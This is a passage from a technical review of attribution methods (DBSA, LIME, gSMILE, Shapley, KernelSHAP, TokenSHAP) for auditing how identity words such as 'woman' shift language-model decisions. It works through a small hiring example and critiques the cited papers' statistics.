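4. Calculate the cosine similarities between pairs of original answers. These form the null distribution, which shows how much the answers vary by chance.
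5. Calculate the similarities between original and altered answers. These form the alternative distribution.
6. Calculate the energy distance between the original and altered answers. This is the effect size.
7. Pool the two sets of answers, split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate the energy distance. The code does this 500 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with an energy distance at least as large as the real one.
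8. Average the effect sizes and p-values over the neighbours, and over all the places where the word occurs.

The energy distance formula printed in the paper has errors in its indices, but the code computes the standard version given above. The method needs many queries. A prompt with 60 different words and three neighbours for each word requires 7,240 answers, 40 for the original prompt and 40 for each of its 180 variants.

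Rauba and colleagues chose energy distance partly because it can detect more than a shift in the average. With cosine distance, though, it reduces to the squared distance between the average embeddings of the two sets, once each embedding has been scaled to length one. An edit that makes the answers more extreme in both directions without changing the average therefore scores zero.

Averaging p-values can also hide a clear effect. If one neighbour gives a p-value of 0.01 and two others give 0.50, the average is 0.34.

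The legal example is a contract in which one company pays another $10 million to develop AI software. DBSA gave high scores to "agreement", "California" and "AI software", and low scores to "product" and "governed". This mainly shows that the scores look plausible, although Rauba and colleagues say it validates the model's behaviour. A lawyer might have expected the deadline or the refund terms to matter most, and the example includes no independent evidence of what the model relied on.

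The clinical example uses a description of a patient to test a model's recommendations. DBSA identified the five words with the largest effects, but none of the effects was statistically significant. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the model is stable, which goes further than the evidence because a test can miss a real effect, and averaging the p-values makes a miss more likely. The five words are also weak evidence about what the model relies on, because some words will always rank highest, even if every difference between them is noise.

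DBSA's neighbour swaps don't usually compare social groups. For an identity swap, an auditor can use the companion method in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), which runs a similar test on any single edit. That paper is more careful about null results, explaining that a non-significant result means only that the test found no shift in meaning by the chosen similarity measure, and that the two output distributions may still differ.

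### In whose favour the answer moved

DBSA's score, like any distance, doesn't show whether a name led to better or worse advice. In the table above, total variation and Jensen-Shannon are the same for a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 as for a rise from 0.85 to 0.95, and KL is positive for both.

To find the direction, the analyst needs a signed outcome, meaning a number that goes up when the answer is better for the person and down when it is worse. For a yes-or-no decision, the log-odds work well:

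log-odds = log [P(yes) / P(no)]

In the example they fall from 2.94 to 1.73, a change of −1.21, so the swap to "woman" hurt the applicant.

Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B decide whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a matched paraphrase did, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence was only 0.005 higher. Neither figure shows which gender the model associated with which job. They fitted a regression to the signed changes and found that making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The original log-odds were usually so far from zero that a shift of this size rarely changed the answer.

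For free text, the signed outcome might be a sentiment score, which rates how positive the wording is. But this score can stay nearly the same when the decision changes. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) compared male and female versions of the same résumés. The sentiment of the models' written reasons differed by 0.01 or less in most comparisons, on a scale from −1 to +1. Yet in all ten combinations of model and assigned role, the models estimated a salary 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version.

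Averaging signed scores can also hide an effect. If an edit helps half the applicants and hurts the other half equally, the average signed change is zero even though the average distance is positive, so it makes sense to report both.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an identity cue can influence the answer through that text. The probability of an answer is then a sum over all the reasoning the model might have written:

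P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reasoning)

A model's answer is often nearly certain by the time its reasoning ends. If 60% of the reasoning it could produce leads to "yes", the probability of "yes" measured after one sample of reasoning may be 0.99 or 0.01, but not 0.60. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Thought Branches* that studying a single sample is inadequate and that analysts should resample the reasoning many times.

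The researchers tested this on hiring by having Qwen3-8B assess eight résumés for an IT job. Each résumé appeared under names suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man, and the model wrote 500 pieces of reasoning for each version. The researchers grouped similar sentences and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind. For example, the chance fell sharply after remarks that the candidate was overqualified. On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap between Black women and White men, so most of the names' influence on the answer seems to have come through the written reasoning. However, the researchers had picked these résumés because the model's answers to them varied, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight.

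Another of their experiments tests this more directly. They gave a model questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the first part of this reasoning after the same question without the hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times. The more of the reasoning they pasted, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, so the reasoning itself carried the hint's influence. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) applies the same technique to medical questions. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) found that only some hints acted mainly through the reasoning, while others acted mainly on the answer directly. An auditor could test a gender cue the same way if users can see and edit the model's full reasoning.

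Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, offer a method called AttriCoT that takes less computation and needs no resampling. It keeps one piece of reasoning fixed, removes parts of the prompt or the reasoning one at a time, and measures the change in the average log-probability of each later part. This takes roughly one run of the model for each part. Because the reasoning is fixed, the score linking "woman" directly to the final answer leaves out any effect the word had by changing the reasoning, so an auditor would also have to check the scores linking "woman" to each reasoning step.

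Reasoning can make a model's answers more sensitive to identity swaps. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) had three open models predict whether people earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would default on a debt. Each description came in two versions that differed only in sex or race. The two versions got different answers in 688 of 41,404 pairs with reasoning off and in 3,576 with it on. The researchers also stopped the reasoning at ten points and forced an answer at each. In the pairs where reasoning had created a disagreement, the average gap between the two versions in the probability of "yes" rose from 0.02 without reasoning to 0.84 by the end.

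Among these new disagreements, the models answered "yes" only for the male or White version in 1,638 pairs, and only for the female or non-White version in 1,870. These totals are close, but they mix good and bad outcomes, because "yes" means a high income in one task and a crime or a default in the others. On income, the split was close to even, with a high income predicted for only the man in 754 pairs and for only the woman in 697. On reoffending, the models predicted a new crime for only the non-White version in 559 pairs, and for only the White version in 315. Nearly all of that imbalance came from two of the three models.

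An even split like the one for income could arise if changing a few words altered the model's reasoning without favoring either sex. Pan and colleagues ruled out random sampling by always taking the most likely token, but this doesn't rule out a general sensitivity to small edits. The imbalance on reoffending is harder to explain by such sensitivity.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that reasoning has the opposite overall effect, making moral judgments more consistent across demographic versions of the same case. Its measure is unsigned, so it can't show whether the remaining harsher judgments fell on minority or majority groups.

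## Fitting a simple model around one prompt

An analyst who alters a prompt many times gets a number for each version, such as the probability of "yes" or the distance from the original answer, and must then turn these numbers into one score per word. LIME fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the altered prompts and their numbers, and uses its coefficients as the scores. gSMILE applies the same idea to generated text.

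### LIME's objective

LIME writes each altered prompt as a list of ones and zeros, z, with 1 for each word it keeps and 0 for each word it removes. The original prompt is all ones. The surrogate g is a weighted sum:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each coefficient is the predicted change in the output when that word is present. Ribeiro and colleagues choose the coefficients that make a weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible:

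loss = Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's measured output for the altered prompt, D is the distance between that prompt and the original prompt x, and σ controls how quickly the weight π falls with distance. If D is the cosine distance between the lists of ones and zeros and σ is 0.25, a 16-word prompt with one word removed has a weight of 0.98, with eight removed it has 0.25, and with twelve removed it has 0.02. The surrogate therefore has to match the model closely for prompts similar to the original, but can be badly wrong about distant ones.

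LIME also limits the explanation to K words to keep it readable. It picks the words with Lasso, a regression method that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then refits the linear model using only those words. This limit can cause an auditor to miss an identity cue. If K is 5 and "woman" has the sixth-largest effect, the explanation omits it even though it influenced the answer.

### Fitting the hiring example

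The example with "woman" and "engineer" is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the full description has a weight of 1, the two descriptions missing one word have 0.5 each, and the description missing both has 0.1. The best-fitting surrogate is:

predicted probability = 0.567 − 0.08 × "woman" + 0.12 × "engineer"

| Words kept | Weight | Measured probability | Surrogate's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
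| "woman" and "engineer" | 1 | 0.60 | 0.607 |
| "woman" only | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.487 |
| "engineer" only | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.687 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.567 |

The surrogate gives "woman" a score of −0.08 and "engineer" a score of 0.12, whereas deleting one word at a time gave −0.10 and 0.10. The difference comes from the description with neither word, which one-at-a-time deletion never uses. Giving that description zero weight would reproduce the deletion scores exactly, while weighting all four descriptions equally would give −0.05 and 0.15. The analyst's choice of weights can therefore double the size of the score for "woman" even when the model's behaviour stays the same.

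No choice of weights makes the surrogate match all four probabilities, because an additive formula gives "woman" the same weight whether or not "engineer" is present. That weight, −0.08, is a compromise between the word's effect without "engineer" (0) and its effect with "engineer" (−0.10).

Adding a term for the two words together would fix this:

probability = 0.50 + 0 × "woman" + 0.20 × "engineer" − 0.10 × "woman" × "engineer"

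This matches every value, but it no longer gives one score per word. It also becomes unmanageable for longer prompts, since six words already have 15 pairs.

The usual measure of fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate reproduces the model's responses, is the weighted R²:

weighted R² = 1 − (weighted squared error) / (weighted squared variation around the mean)

A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the average. The surrogate above has a high score, 0.94, but an auditor who saw only that score and the coefficients could not tell that the penalty for "woman" applies only to engineers.

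### gSMILE step by step

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models Using SMILE*, adapt this procedure to models that return text:

1. Split the prompt into words and make altered prompts by leaving some of them out. Record each altered prompt as ones and zeros, as LIME does.
2. Have the language model answer the original prompt and every altered one.
3. Measure the Word Mover's Distance between each altered prompt and the original.
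4. Convert this distance δ into a weight with a Gaussian curve, exp(−(δ/σ²)²).
5. Measure the Wasserstein distance between each new answer and the original answer.
6. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the distance between answers from the ones and zeros.
7. Display the coefficients as a heatmap, with darker red for more influential words.

gSMILE's weights differ from LIME's in two ways. Word Mover's Distance depends on meaning, so two prompts that each lack one word can have different weights. The printed formula also squares σ² again, so the weights fall off at a different rate for the same σ. With σ at 0.5 and a distance of 0.25, LIME's formula gives a weight of 0.78 and gSMILE's gives 0.37. Since weights affect scores, a comparison of the two methods needs to report more than the value of σ.

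The sign of a coefficient also means something different in gSMILE than in LIME. LIME's outcome is usually a probability, so a negative coefficient means that the word lowers that probability. gSMILE's outcome is the distance from the original answer, so an influential word gets a negative coefficient if keeping it in the prompt reduces that distance.

In the hiring example, the total variation distance from the original output is 0 for the full description and 0.10 for each of the other three. With the same weights as before, the regression gives both "woman" and "engineer" a coefficient of −0.08. Unlike the regression on probabilities, this one doesn't show that one word hurt the applicant and the other helped her. A heatmap that shows influential words in the darkest red has to reverse or drop the minus sign, and it would shade both words equally.

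### One answer per prompt

The paper's mathematical introduction defines the outcome as a distance between two output distributions, but in the procedure the paper then describes, the model produces one text for each altered prompt, and gSMILE compares it with the one text produced for the original prompt. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025), a master's thesis on the method, describes the same comparison. Here, "distribution" means the collection of numbers that represents a text's meaning, not the probabilities of different answers.

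This matters because answers vary from run to run. Suppose the model answers "yes" to the full hiring prompt with probability 0.60, and the distance between two answers is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. In 40% of analyses, the original answer will be "no". If the analyst samples a new answer for every prompt, including the full one, the randomly drawn original answer determines the sign of the average coefficient for "woman", which is +0.08 when that answer was "yes" and −0.08 when it was "no".

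gSMILE does include a significance test, which resembles the one in DBSA. It pools two sets of numbers, X and Y, draws two random samples from the pool 100,000 times, and counts how often their Wasserstein distance exceeds the distance between X and Y. In DBSA, each set comes from many answers to one prompt, so the p-value takes account of random variation between answers.

With one answer per prompt, X and Y must each be the numbers that describe a single text. The test then checks whether the two collections of numbers look as if they came from the same pool. It can't show whether the model would have given an equally different answer if it had been run again on the unchanged prompt. Pooling also ignores which number belongs to which dimension of meaning. Texts represented by (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) would have a distance of zero in this test, even though the two representations point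 in very different directions.

Dehghani and colleagues exclude results with high p-values from the analysis. If that means dropping altered prompts whose answers barely changed, it would bias the scores, because those prompts are the evidence that the missing words didn't matter.

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) criticises gSMILE's reliance on regenerated text as noisy and expensive. Its alternative method queries the commercial model only once and keeps that answer fixed. A smaller open model calculates the probability of the answer given each altered prompt. Picov and Goru fit a weighted linear surrogate to the changes in probability, then divide the absolute value of each coefficient by the sum of all the absolute values, so the scores are non-negative and add up to 1.

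The researchers compared gSMILE and RoPE-LIME on 50 general-knowledge questions, for which they had marked the five most influential words by hand. gSMILE explained GPT-4o mini, and RoPE-LIME used Qwen-8B to calculate probabilities. On a ranking measure where random scores would average 0.5, RoPE-LIME got 0.56 and gSMILE got 0.43. RoPE-LIME did better, but neither result is impressive, and the labels reflect which words the researchers thought should matter.

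Using a stand-in model poses a more basic problem for an audit of bias, because the scores describe how Qwen-8B reacts to the altered prompts. If GPT-4o mini treats women differently and Qwen-8B does not, RoPE-LIME could give "woman" a score near zero.

### How well the line fits

Dehghani and colleagues report gSMILE's fidelity for three older models on the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" The table gives the weighted R², with the adjusted value in brackets.

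| Altered prompts | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA 3.1 70B | Claude 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.71 (0.64) | 0.71 (0.64) | 0.72 (0.65) |
| 64 | 0.34 (0.27) | 0.48 (0.43) | 0.37 (0.30) |
| 128 | 0.45 (0.42) | 0.24 (0.21) | 0.15 (0.11) |
| 256 | 0.43 (0.41) | 0.24 (0.22) | 0.27 (0.25) |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 0.70 for Claude 2.1 with 32 altered prompts.) The adjusted value corrects for the fact that a regression with more coefficients fits any data better, even noise. For N altered prompts and p words, the formula is:

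adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (N − 1) / (N − p − 1)

The reported values match this formula when p is 6, the number of words in the prompt. Keeping or dropping each of six words gives only 2⁶ = 64 different versions, including the original and an empty prompt, so an analysis with 128 or 256 altered prompts must repeat many versions. If gSMILE keeps or drops each word with equal probability, 32 random draws cover about 25 of the 64 versions, and 256 draws cover nearly all.

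Dehghani and colleagues interpret the high R² with 32 altered prompts as a sign that agreement peaks early, and suggest using 64 to 128 as a compromise. A more cautious reading is that the small sample inflates R². Without weights, fitting six word coefficients to 32 random numbers would give an average R² of about 0.19, compared with 0.02 for 256. Adjusted R² corrects for this and still falls sharply as prompts are added. But it treats all 32 prompts as equally informative, when the Gaussian weights may leave only a few with much influence on the fit.

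The figures also move up and down, with GPT-3.5 lower at 64 than at 128 and Claude 2.1 lower at 128 than at 256. This suggests chance plays a large part, and the tables include no error ranges.

The paper cites smaller prediction errors as a benefit of larger samples. For GPT-3.5, the weighted mean squared error fell from 0.039 with 32 altered prompts to 0.012 with 256. But R² fell too, which can happen only if the distances varied less. For all three models, the reported figures imply that the variance of the distances shrank by a factor of at least five. This drop is hard to explain, because the altered prompts come from the same 64 versions whatever the sample size. The smaller error doesn't show that the surrogate became better at explaining the differences between answers.

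The values at 256 are probably the most informative, because they cover almost every possible version of the prompt. At 256, the surrogate leaves 57% of the variation unexplained for GPT-3.5, 76% for LLaMA and 73% for Claude. Part of this must come from words that depend on each other. An additive surrogate predicts that removing two words changes the answer by the sum of their separate effects. But the question makes little sense once either "meaning" or "life" is gone, so removing the other word too should have little further effect.

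Random variation between answers could explain some of the rest. With 256 altered prompts, each version occurs about four times, so an analyst could separate this noise from interactions between words. Differences among answers to identical prompts are noise, which no surrogate could predict. If the surrogate also misses the average for each version, the words interact.

The paper's argument for a linear surrogate assumes that the model is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the prompt. This bound doesn't make the relationship linear. Ribeiro and colleagues had warned that if a model is highly non-linear close to the original input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested showing users an estimate of the fit along with the explanation. This seems essential for language models, because the heatmap for a surrogate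 with an R² of 0.24 looks just as convincing as the heatmap for one with an R² of 0.94.

*LIME-LLM* (2026) attributes part of the problem to masking, which damages the text, especially when meaning depends on several words together, as in judgments of toxic language. The paper proposes filling the gaps with fluent text. This may make the responses more regular, but "woman" could still affect the answer only when "engineer" is present.

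A surrogate with a high R² may still fit poorly on the prompts closest to the one it is meant to explain. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted surrogates around 50 points where a small neural network was almost undecided between two classes, then tested them on fresh points nearby. Compared with always predicting the average, the surrogates reduced the squared error by 74% across the whole neighbourhood but by only 26% close to the point being explained. Only about 4% of the test points were that close, so the weaker fit there had little effect on the overall figure. An auditor should therefore check the surrogate separately on prompts that are missing only one or two words.

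Burger also explained a classifier's predictions for 250 people in a census dataset, using several methods to generate the altered inputs. The choice of method changed the surrogates' coefficients but did not comparably change how well they predicted the classifier's output. Two auditors could therefore report different scores for "woman" from surrogates that fit equally well, and they could not use fidelity alone to decide which score to believe.

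### Distance measures, run times and stated limits

Dehghani and colleagues chose gSMILE's pair of distances because it had the highest R² in a comparison on GPT-3.5. The comparison also included BayLIME, a version of LIME that uses Bayesian regression. The paper uses the abbreviation WMD for both Word Mover's Distance and the Wasserstein distance.

| Distance between prompts | Distance between answers | R², ordinary regression | R², BayLIME |
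| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Cosine | WMD | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| WMD | WMD | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| WMD | Cosine | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| WMD and cosine | WMD and cosine | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The paper reports using 30 altered prompts for these results, but the adjusted values are consistent with 32, and the best score, 0.71, is the same as in the earlier table. This pairing scored only 0.34 with 64 altered prompts, and there are no results for the alternatives at that size. The rows also use different measures of the change in the answer, so the surrogates were predicting different quantities. A distance that is easy to predict from the words may not capture the change that an auditor cares about.

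With 60 altered prompts, gSMILE took 171 seconds on GPT-3.5, 119 on LLaMA 3.1 and 373 on Claude 2.1. LIME took 157, 113 and 355 seconds, so gSMILE's more complicated distance measure added 5% to 9%. Most of the time is probably spent waiting for the models' answers, which makes accounting for random variation slow. Sampling 40 answers to each of the 60 altered prompts would take 2,400 queries, or about two hours on GPT-3.5 if each answer took as long as in this test and the analyst sent the prompts one by one.

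Longer prompts are harder to sample well because they have more possible versions. The 19-word interview request about the woman engineer has 524,288, so even the 1,024 altered prompts that Dehghani and colleagues used for one instruction would cover less than 0.2% of them.

Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge the cost and several other limits. Removing a word can change the answer far more than it changes the prompt's meaning, which undermines the assumption of smoothness. Broken prompts can lead models to invent things, which adds noise to the scores. Some models have no programming interface, so users have to run them on their own hardware. For future work, the researchers suggest replacing words instead of only removing them, and checking whether a highly scored word drives the model's behaviour.

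### A surrogate trained across many prompts

LIME and gSMILE fit a new surrogate model for each prompt. ESCI, the method in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026), instead trains one surrogate on 20,000 samples and then uses it to score the sentences of new prompts.

The first is an energy-based model, which assigns a number, called the energy, to each pair of a prompt and an answer. Training lowers the energy of real pairs from the language model and raises the energy of mismatched pairs. Some mismatched pairs combine a prompt with an answer written by a person or another model. Others combine part of a prompt with part of an answer to a different prompt, so the energy model has to learn which sentences belong together.

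The second part is a small network that selects the prompt sentences most relevant to a chosen sentence in the answer. Its training minimises:

energy(selected sentences, answer sentence) − energy(other sentences, answer sentence) + penalty for selecting many sentences

The selected sentences should fit the answer well, and the rest should fit it badly. After training, scoring a new prompt requires no more queries to the language model.

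Rezaee and colleagues compared ESCI with a version of LIME that removes whole sentences and measures how much of the chosen answer sentence survives in the new text. LIME used 1,000 queries for each prompt, so it would take 20 prompts to match ESCI's 20,000 training queries. If LIME used 60 queries per prompt, as in gSMILE's timing test, it would take 334 prompts to exceed that total. Training ESCI also took about 30 hours on two graphics processors.

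To test the scores, the researchers had models write short biographies from lists of facts. They ran each model again with only the sentences selected by the scores, then with only the others, and measured how strongly each new text supported the original answer sentence. The difference between the two results should be large if the selected sentences were important. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.11 with ESCI and 0.13 with LIME. For Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.23 with ESCI and 0.25 with LIME. Random selection gave negative values for both models. LIME's lead was much larger when the researchers instead compared sentence embeddings or measured the probability of the original sentence. They attribute this to LIME's preference for sentences that share words with the answer.

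ESCI therefore needs fewer queries for large numbers of prompts, with some loss of accuracy, but it isn't well suited to identity cues. It scores whole sentences, so it can't separate "woman" from "engineer" when both are in the same sentence. It also learns mainly from which prompts and answers occur together, and Rezaee and colleagues describe its scores as observational, not causal. If a model rejected women without mentioning gender, the wording of its answers might contain little to link the rejection to the sentence with "woman" in it. To find that link, an auditor still has to change the word and run the model again.

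## Sharing the effect among words with Shapley values

A surrogate's scores depend on weights that the analyst picks. The Shapley value removes that choice. Once the analyst has decided what to measure and how to take a word out, each word has only one possible score. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way for players to divide what they earned together. For a prompt, the players are the words, and the amount to divide is the difference between the output with all the words and the output with none.

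### The formula and its axioms

In the hiring example, the probability of a recommendation is 0.50 with neither word and 0.60 with both, so there is 0.10 to divide. The two words can enter the description in two orders:

| Order | Change when "woman" enters | Change when "engineer" enters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "woman", then "engineer" | 0 | +0.10 |
| "engineer", then "woman" | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.05 | +0.15 |

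For n words, the formula is:

score of word i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S runs over every set of the other words, |S| is the number of words in it, and v(S) is the output when the prompt contains only those words. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, list four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together. In terms of prompts, they are:

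- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole change in the output.
- Symmetry: two words that have the same effect in every combination get the same score.
- Dummy: a word that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if an auditor adds two outputs together, each word's score for the total is the sum of its two separate scores.

Shapley's original theory assumes that a group with no players earns nothing, but a language model still answers an empty prompt. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) therefore measures everything relative to the output for the empty prompt. This is why the two words share 0.10 rather than 0.60.

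Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from slightly different properties. One is local accuracy, which requires the explanation to reproduce the model's output for the full prompt. The surrogate in the hiring example fails this slightly, predicting 0.607 when the measured value is 0.60. Another is consistency, which requires that a word's score not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

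### Three scores for "woman"

The same four probabilities have now produced three different scores for "woman":

| Method | "woman" | "engineer" | Sum | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | What would change if this word alone were missing from this prompt? |
| Local surrogate | −0.08 | +0.12 | +0.04 | Which fixed weights best predict the output, mainly for similar prompts? |
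| Shapley value | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.10 | What share of the total change goes to this word? |

The Shapley value is half the deletion score because the model penalises "woman" by 0.10 only when "engineer" is also present, and the Shapley value splits this interaction equally between the two words. The split satisfies the axioms, but an auditor might reasonably object that if a model marks down women engineers and not men engineers, most people would attribute the whole 0.10 to gender. The deletion score is closer to what a woman engineer would want to know, leaving aside the damage that deletion does to a sentence.

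Shapley values do better than deletion scores when a prompt signals gender more than once. Suppose a model lowers the probability by 0.10 when the prompt contains either "woman" or "she", and having both makes no further difference. Deleting one leaves the other, so both deletion scores are zero. The Shapley value gives each word −0.05. With five such cues, each would get only −0.02, so an auditor should add up the scores of all the cues for the same identity, or treat them as one unit from the start.

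### KernelSHAP

The formula needs the output for every subset of the words. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression gives the same answer. Their method, KernelSHAP, fits the same kind of additive surrogate as LIME but replaces LIME's distance-based weights. In a prompt of n words, a version that keeps k of them has the weight:

weight = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. The weight is infinite for the full prompt and the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match both exactly. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes these two conditions as constraints on the regression. The *shapr* (2025) package can instead use a very large weight, such as a million.

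In the hiring example, the constraints fix the starting value at 0.50 and make the two scores add up to 0.10. If "woman" gets x, "engineer" must get 0.10 − x. The two one-word descriptions have equal weights, so the regression minimises:

(0.50 − [0.50 + x])² + (0.70 − [0.60 − x])² = x² + (0.10 + x)²

The minimum is at x = −0.05, which is the Shapley value. The fitted surrogate predicts 0.45 for "woman" alone and 0.65 for "engineer" alone. Both predictions are 0.05 too low, so a surrogate whose coefficients are exact Shapley values can still predict the model's behaviour imperfectly.

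KernelSHAP weights the shortened prompts very differently from LIME. For a 16-word prompt, with the settings used earlier, LIME gives a weight of 0.98 to a version missing one word and about 0.0001 to a version with only one word left. KernelSHAP gives both a weight of 0.0625. Its scores therefore depend heavily on fragments such as "engineer" alone, which are very unlike normal text.

A 16-word prompt has 65,536 versions, so analysts sample them, choosing those with higher weights more often. Each answer helps estimate every word's score. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a precursor to the SHAP paper, compared this regression with averaging over a sample of random orders. The regression was much more accurate on two decision trees, one using 10 features and the other using 3 of 100.

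*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that KernelSHAP by default fills in missing features from a fixed reference, and so assumes that features are independent. Words in a prompt are rarely independent, as the mismatched name and pronoun in the Captum example showed.

### Answers that vary between runs

The efficiency axiom assumes that v(S) is a single number. If an analyst estimates it by sampling answers, two estimates for the same prompt will usually differ. Suppose the true probability for "engineer" alone is 0.70, but the analyst gets 0.66 when calculating the score for "woman" and 0.74 when calculating the one for "engineer". The scores are then −0.03 for "woman" and +0.17 for "engineer", which add up to 0.14 instead of the 0.10 change they are meant to divide.

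Naudot and colleagues restore the axiom by storing the first result for each combination and reusing it. This also saves queries, since ten words need 1,024 results with storage and 10,240 without. But scores that add up correctly can still be wrong. If the stored value for "engineer" is 0.66, the scores are −0.03 and +0.13, which sum to 0.10 as required, but each is off by 0.02. The researchers warn that storing results can make a model look less random than it is. An analyst can reduce the error by averaging many answers per combination and storing the averages.

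They also tried to reduce the computation by calculating Shapley values within a small window of neighbouring words and always keeping the words outside it. With ten words and a window of three, this takes at most 64 combinations. In the full interview request, "woman" and "engineer" are six words apart, so no window of three contains both. If only those two words interact, "woman" would get its deletion score of −0.10 instead of its Shapley value.

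In a test on GPT-4.1 mini with lists of four to ten symptoms, scores from stored results stayed closest to the standard Shapley calculation as the lists grew. Deletion scores fluctuated most, and the window method fell between the two. The standard calculation used new answers each time, so the scores it provided for comparison were also noisy.

### TokenSHAP's sampling and similarity score

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, adapt the approach to models that return only text:

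1. Split the prompt into tokens or longer pieces, and get the model's answer to the full prompt.
2. Make every version that lacks exactly one token.
3. Add a random sample of other versions. A setting called the sampling ratio controls how many.
4. Get one answer to each version and measure its similarity to the original answer.
5. For each token, subtract the average similarity of the versions without it from the average similarity of the versions with it.
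6. Normalise the scores.

The similarity measure is the cosine between the answers' TF-IDF vectors, which count the words in each answer and give more weight to words that few of the answers contain. This measure compares wording rather than meaning. "Invite her" and "I recommend an interview" have a similarity of zero because they share no words, while "I recommend an interview" and "I cannot recommend an interview" would score as very similar.

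The single deletions in step 2 guarantee that every token is missing at least once. When there are no other samples, the score simplifies to:

score of token i = [n / (n − 1)] × (average similarity over all single deletions − similarity without token i)

This ranks the tokens in the same order as ordinary deletion. The paper's pseudocode always produces this result because it caps the number of versions at n, the number of tokens, and the n single deletions already reach that cap. The cap is probably a misprint, since the experiments used much larger samples.

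### Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values

Step 5 is a difference between two plain averages, and this is not how the Shapley formula combines the results. Wang and Jia show that if the analyst draws the versions uniformly at random, the difference estimates another quantity from game theory, the Banzhaf value:

Banzhaf value of word i = [1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹] × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The difference of averages gives every set of other words equal weight. The Shapley value instead gives equal weight to every set size, so the few very small and very large sets count for more. Wang and Jia also prove that no way of sampling the versions makes the difference of averages equal to the Shapley value in general. *TabSHAP* (2026), which applies the same estimator to tabular data, describes it as a proxy for Shapley values.

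Shapley and Banzhaf values are identical for two words, so the hiring example doesn't show the problem, but they can differ when there are more words. One example is the model that lowers the probability by 0.10 when the prompt contains at least one of five gender cues. Adding a cue changes the probability only if the other four are absent, which happens in one-fifth of orders but only one-sixteenth of subsets of the other cues. Each cue therefore has a Shapley value of −0.02 and a Banzhaf value of about −0.006. The five Shapley values add up to the full −0.10, while the Banzhaf values add up to only about −0.03. With four or more words, the two methods can also rank words differently.

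TokenSHAP's samples aren't uniform either, because it always includes the single deletions. Suppose the average similarity for a 20-word prompt is 0.9 across its single deletions and 0.3 across 100 random versions. A word with no influence is present in 19 of the 20 single deletions and about half of the random versions. The average similarity is about 0.47 with the word and 0.31 without it, so the word scores about 0.15, although the dummy axiom requires zero. This raises every word's score by roughly the same amount, so the ranking is less distorted than the scores.

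Normalising may hide this bonus, but it can also hide negative scores. Horovicz and Goldshmidt don't give their normalisation formula. *TabSHAP* subtracts the lowest score from every score and then scales the results to add up to one. In the hiring example, this would turn the Shapley values of −0.05 for "woman" and +0.15 for "engineer" into 0 and 1, so the penalty for "woman" would disappear.

Banzhaf values may still suit an auditor who only wants a ranking, because efficiency then matters less. Wang and Jia prove that Banzhaf rankings tolerate more noise in the worst case than those of any other method in a broad family that includes Shapley values and deletion. They tested this on the related problem of scoring training images, where the noise comes from randomness in training. Across five runs on 20 images, the average rank correlation was 0.86 for Banzhaf values, 0.04 for Shapley values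 and close to zero for deletion. It is unknown whether the advantage is as large for words in a prompt. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) adds that the difference of averages can itself be very noisy, because outputs are usually much larger than the changes a single item causes.

### TokenSHAP's evaluation

Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for language models, and checked whether the inserted words got lower scores than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words itself, and 0.017 for scores assigned at random.

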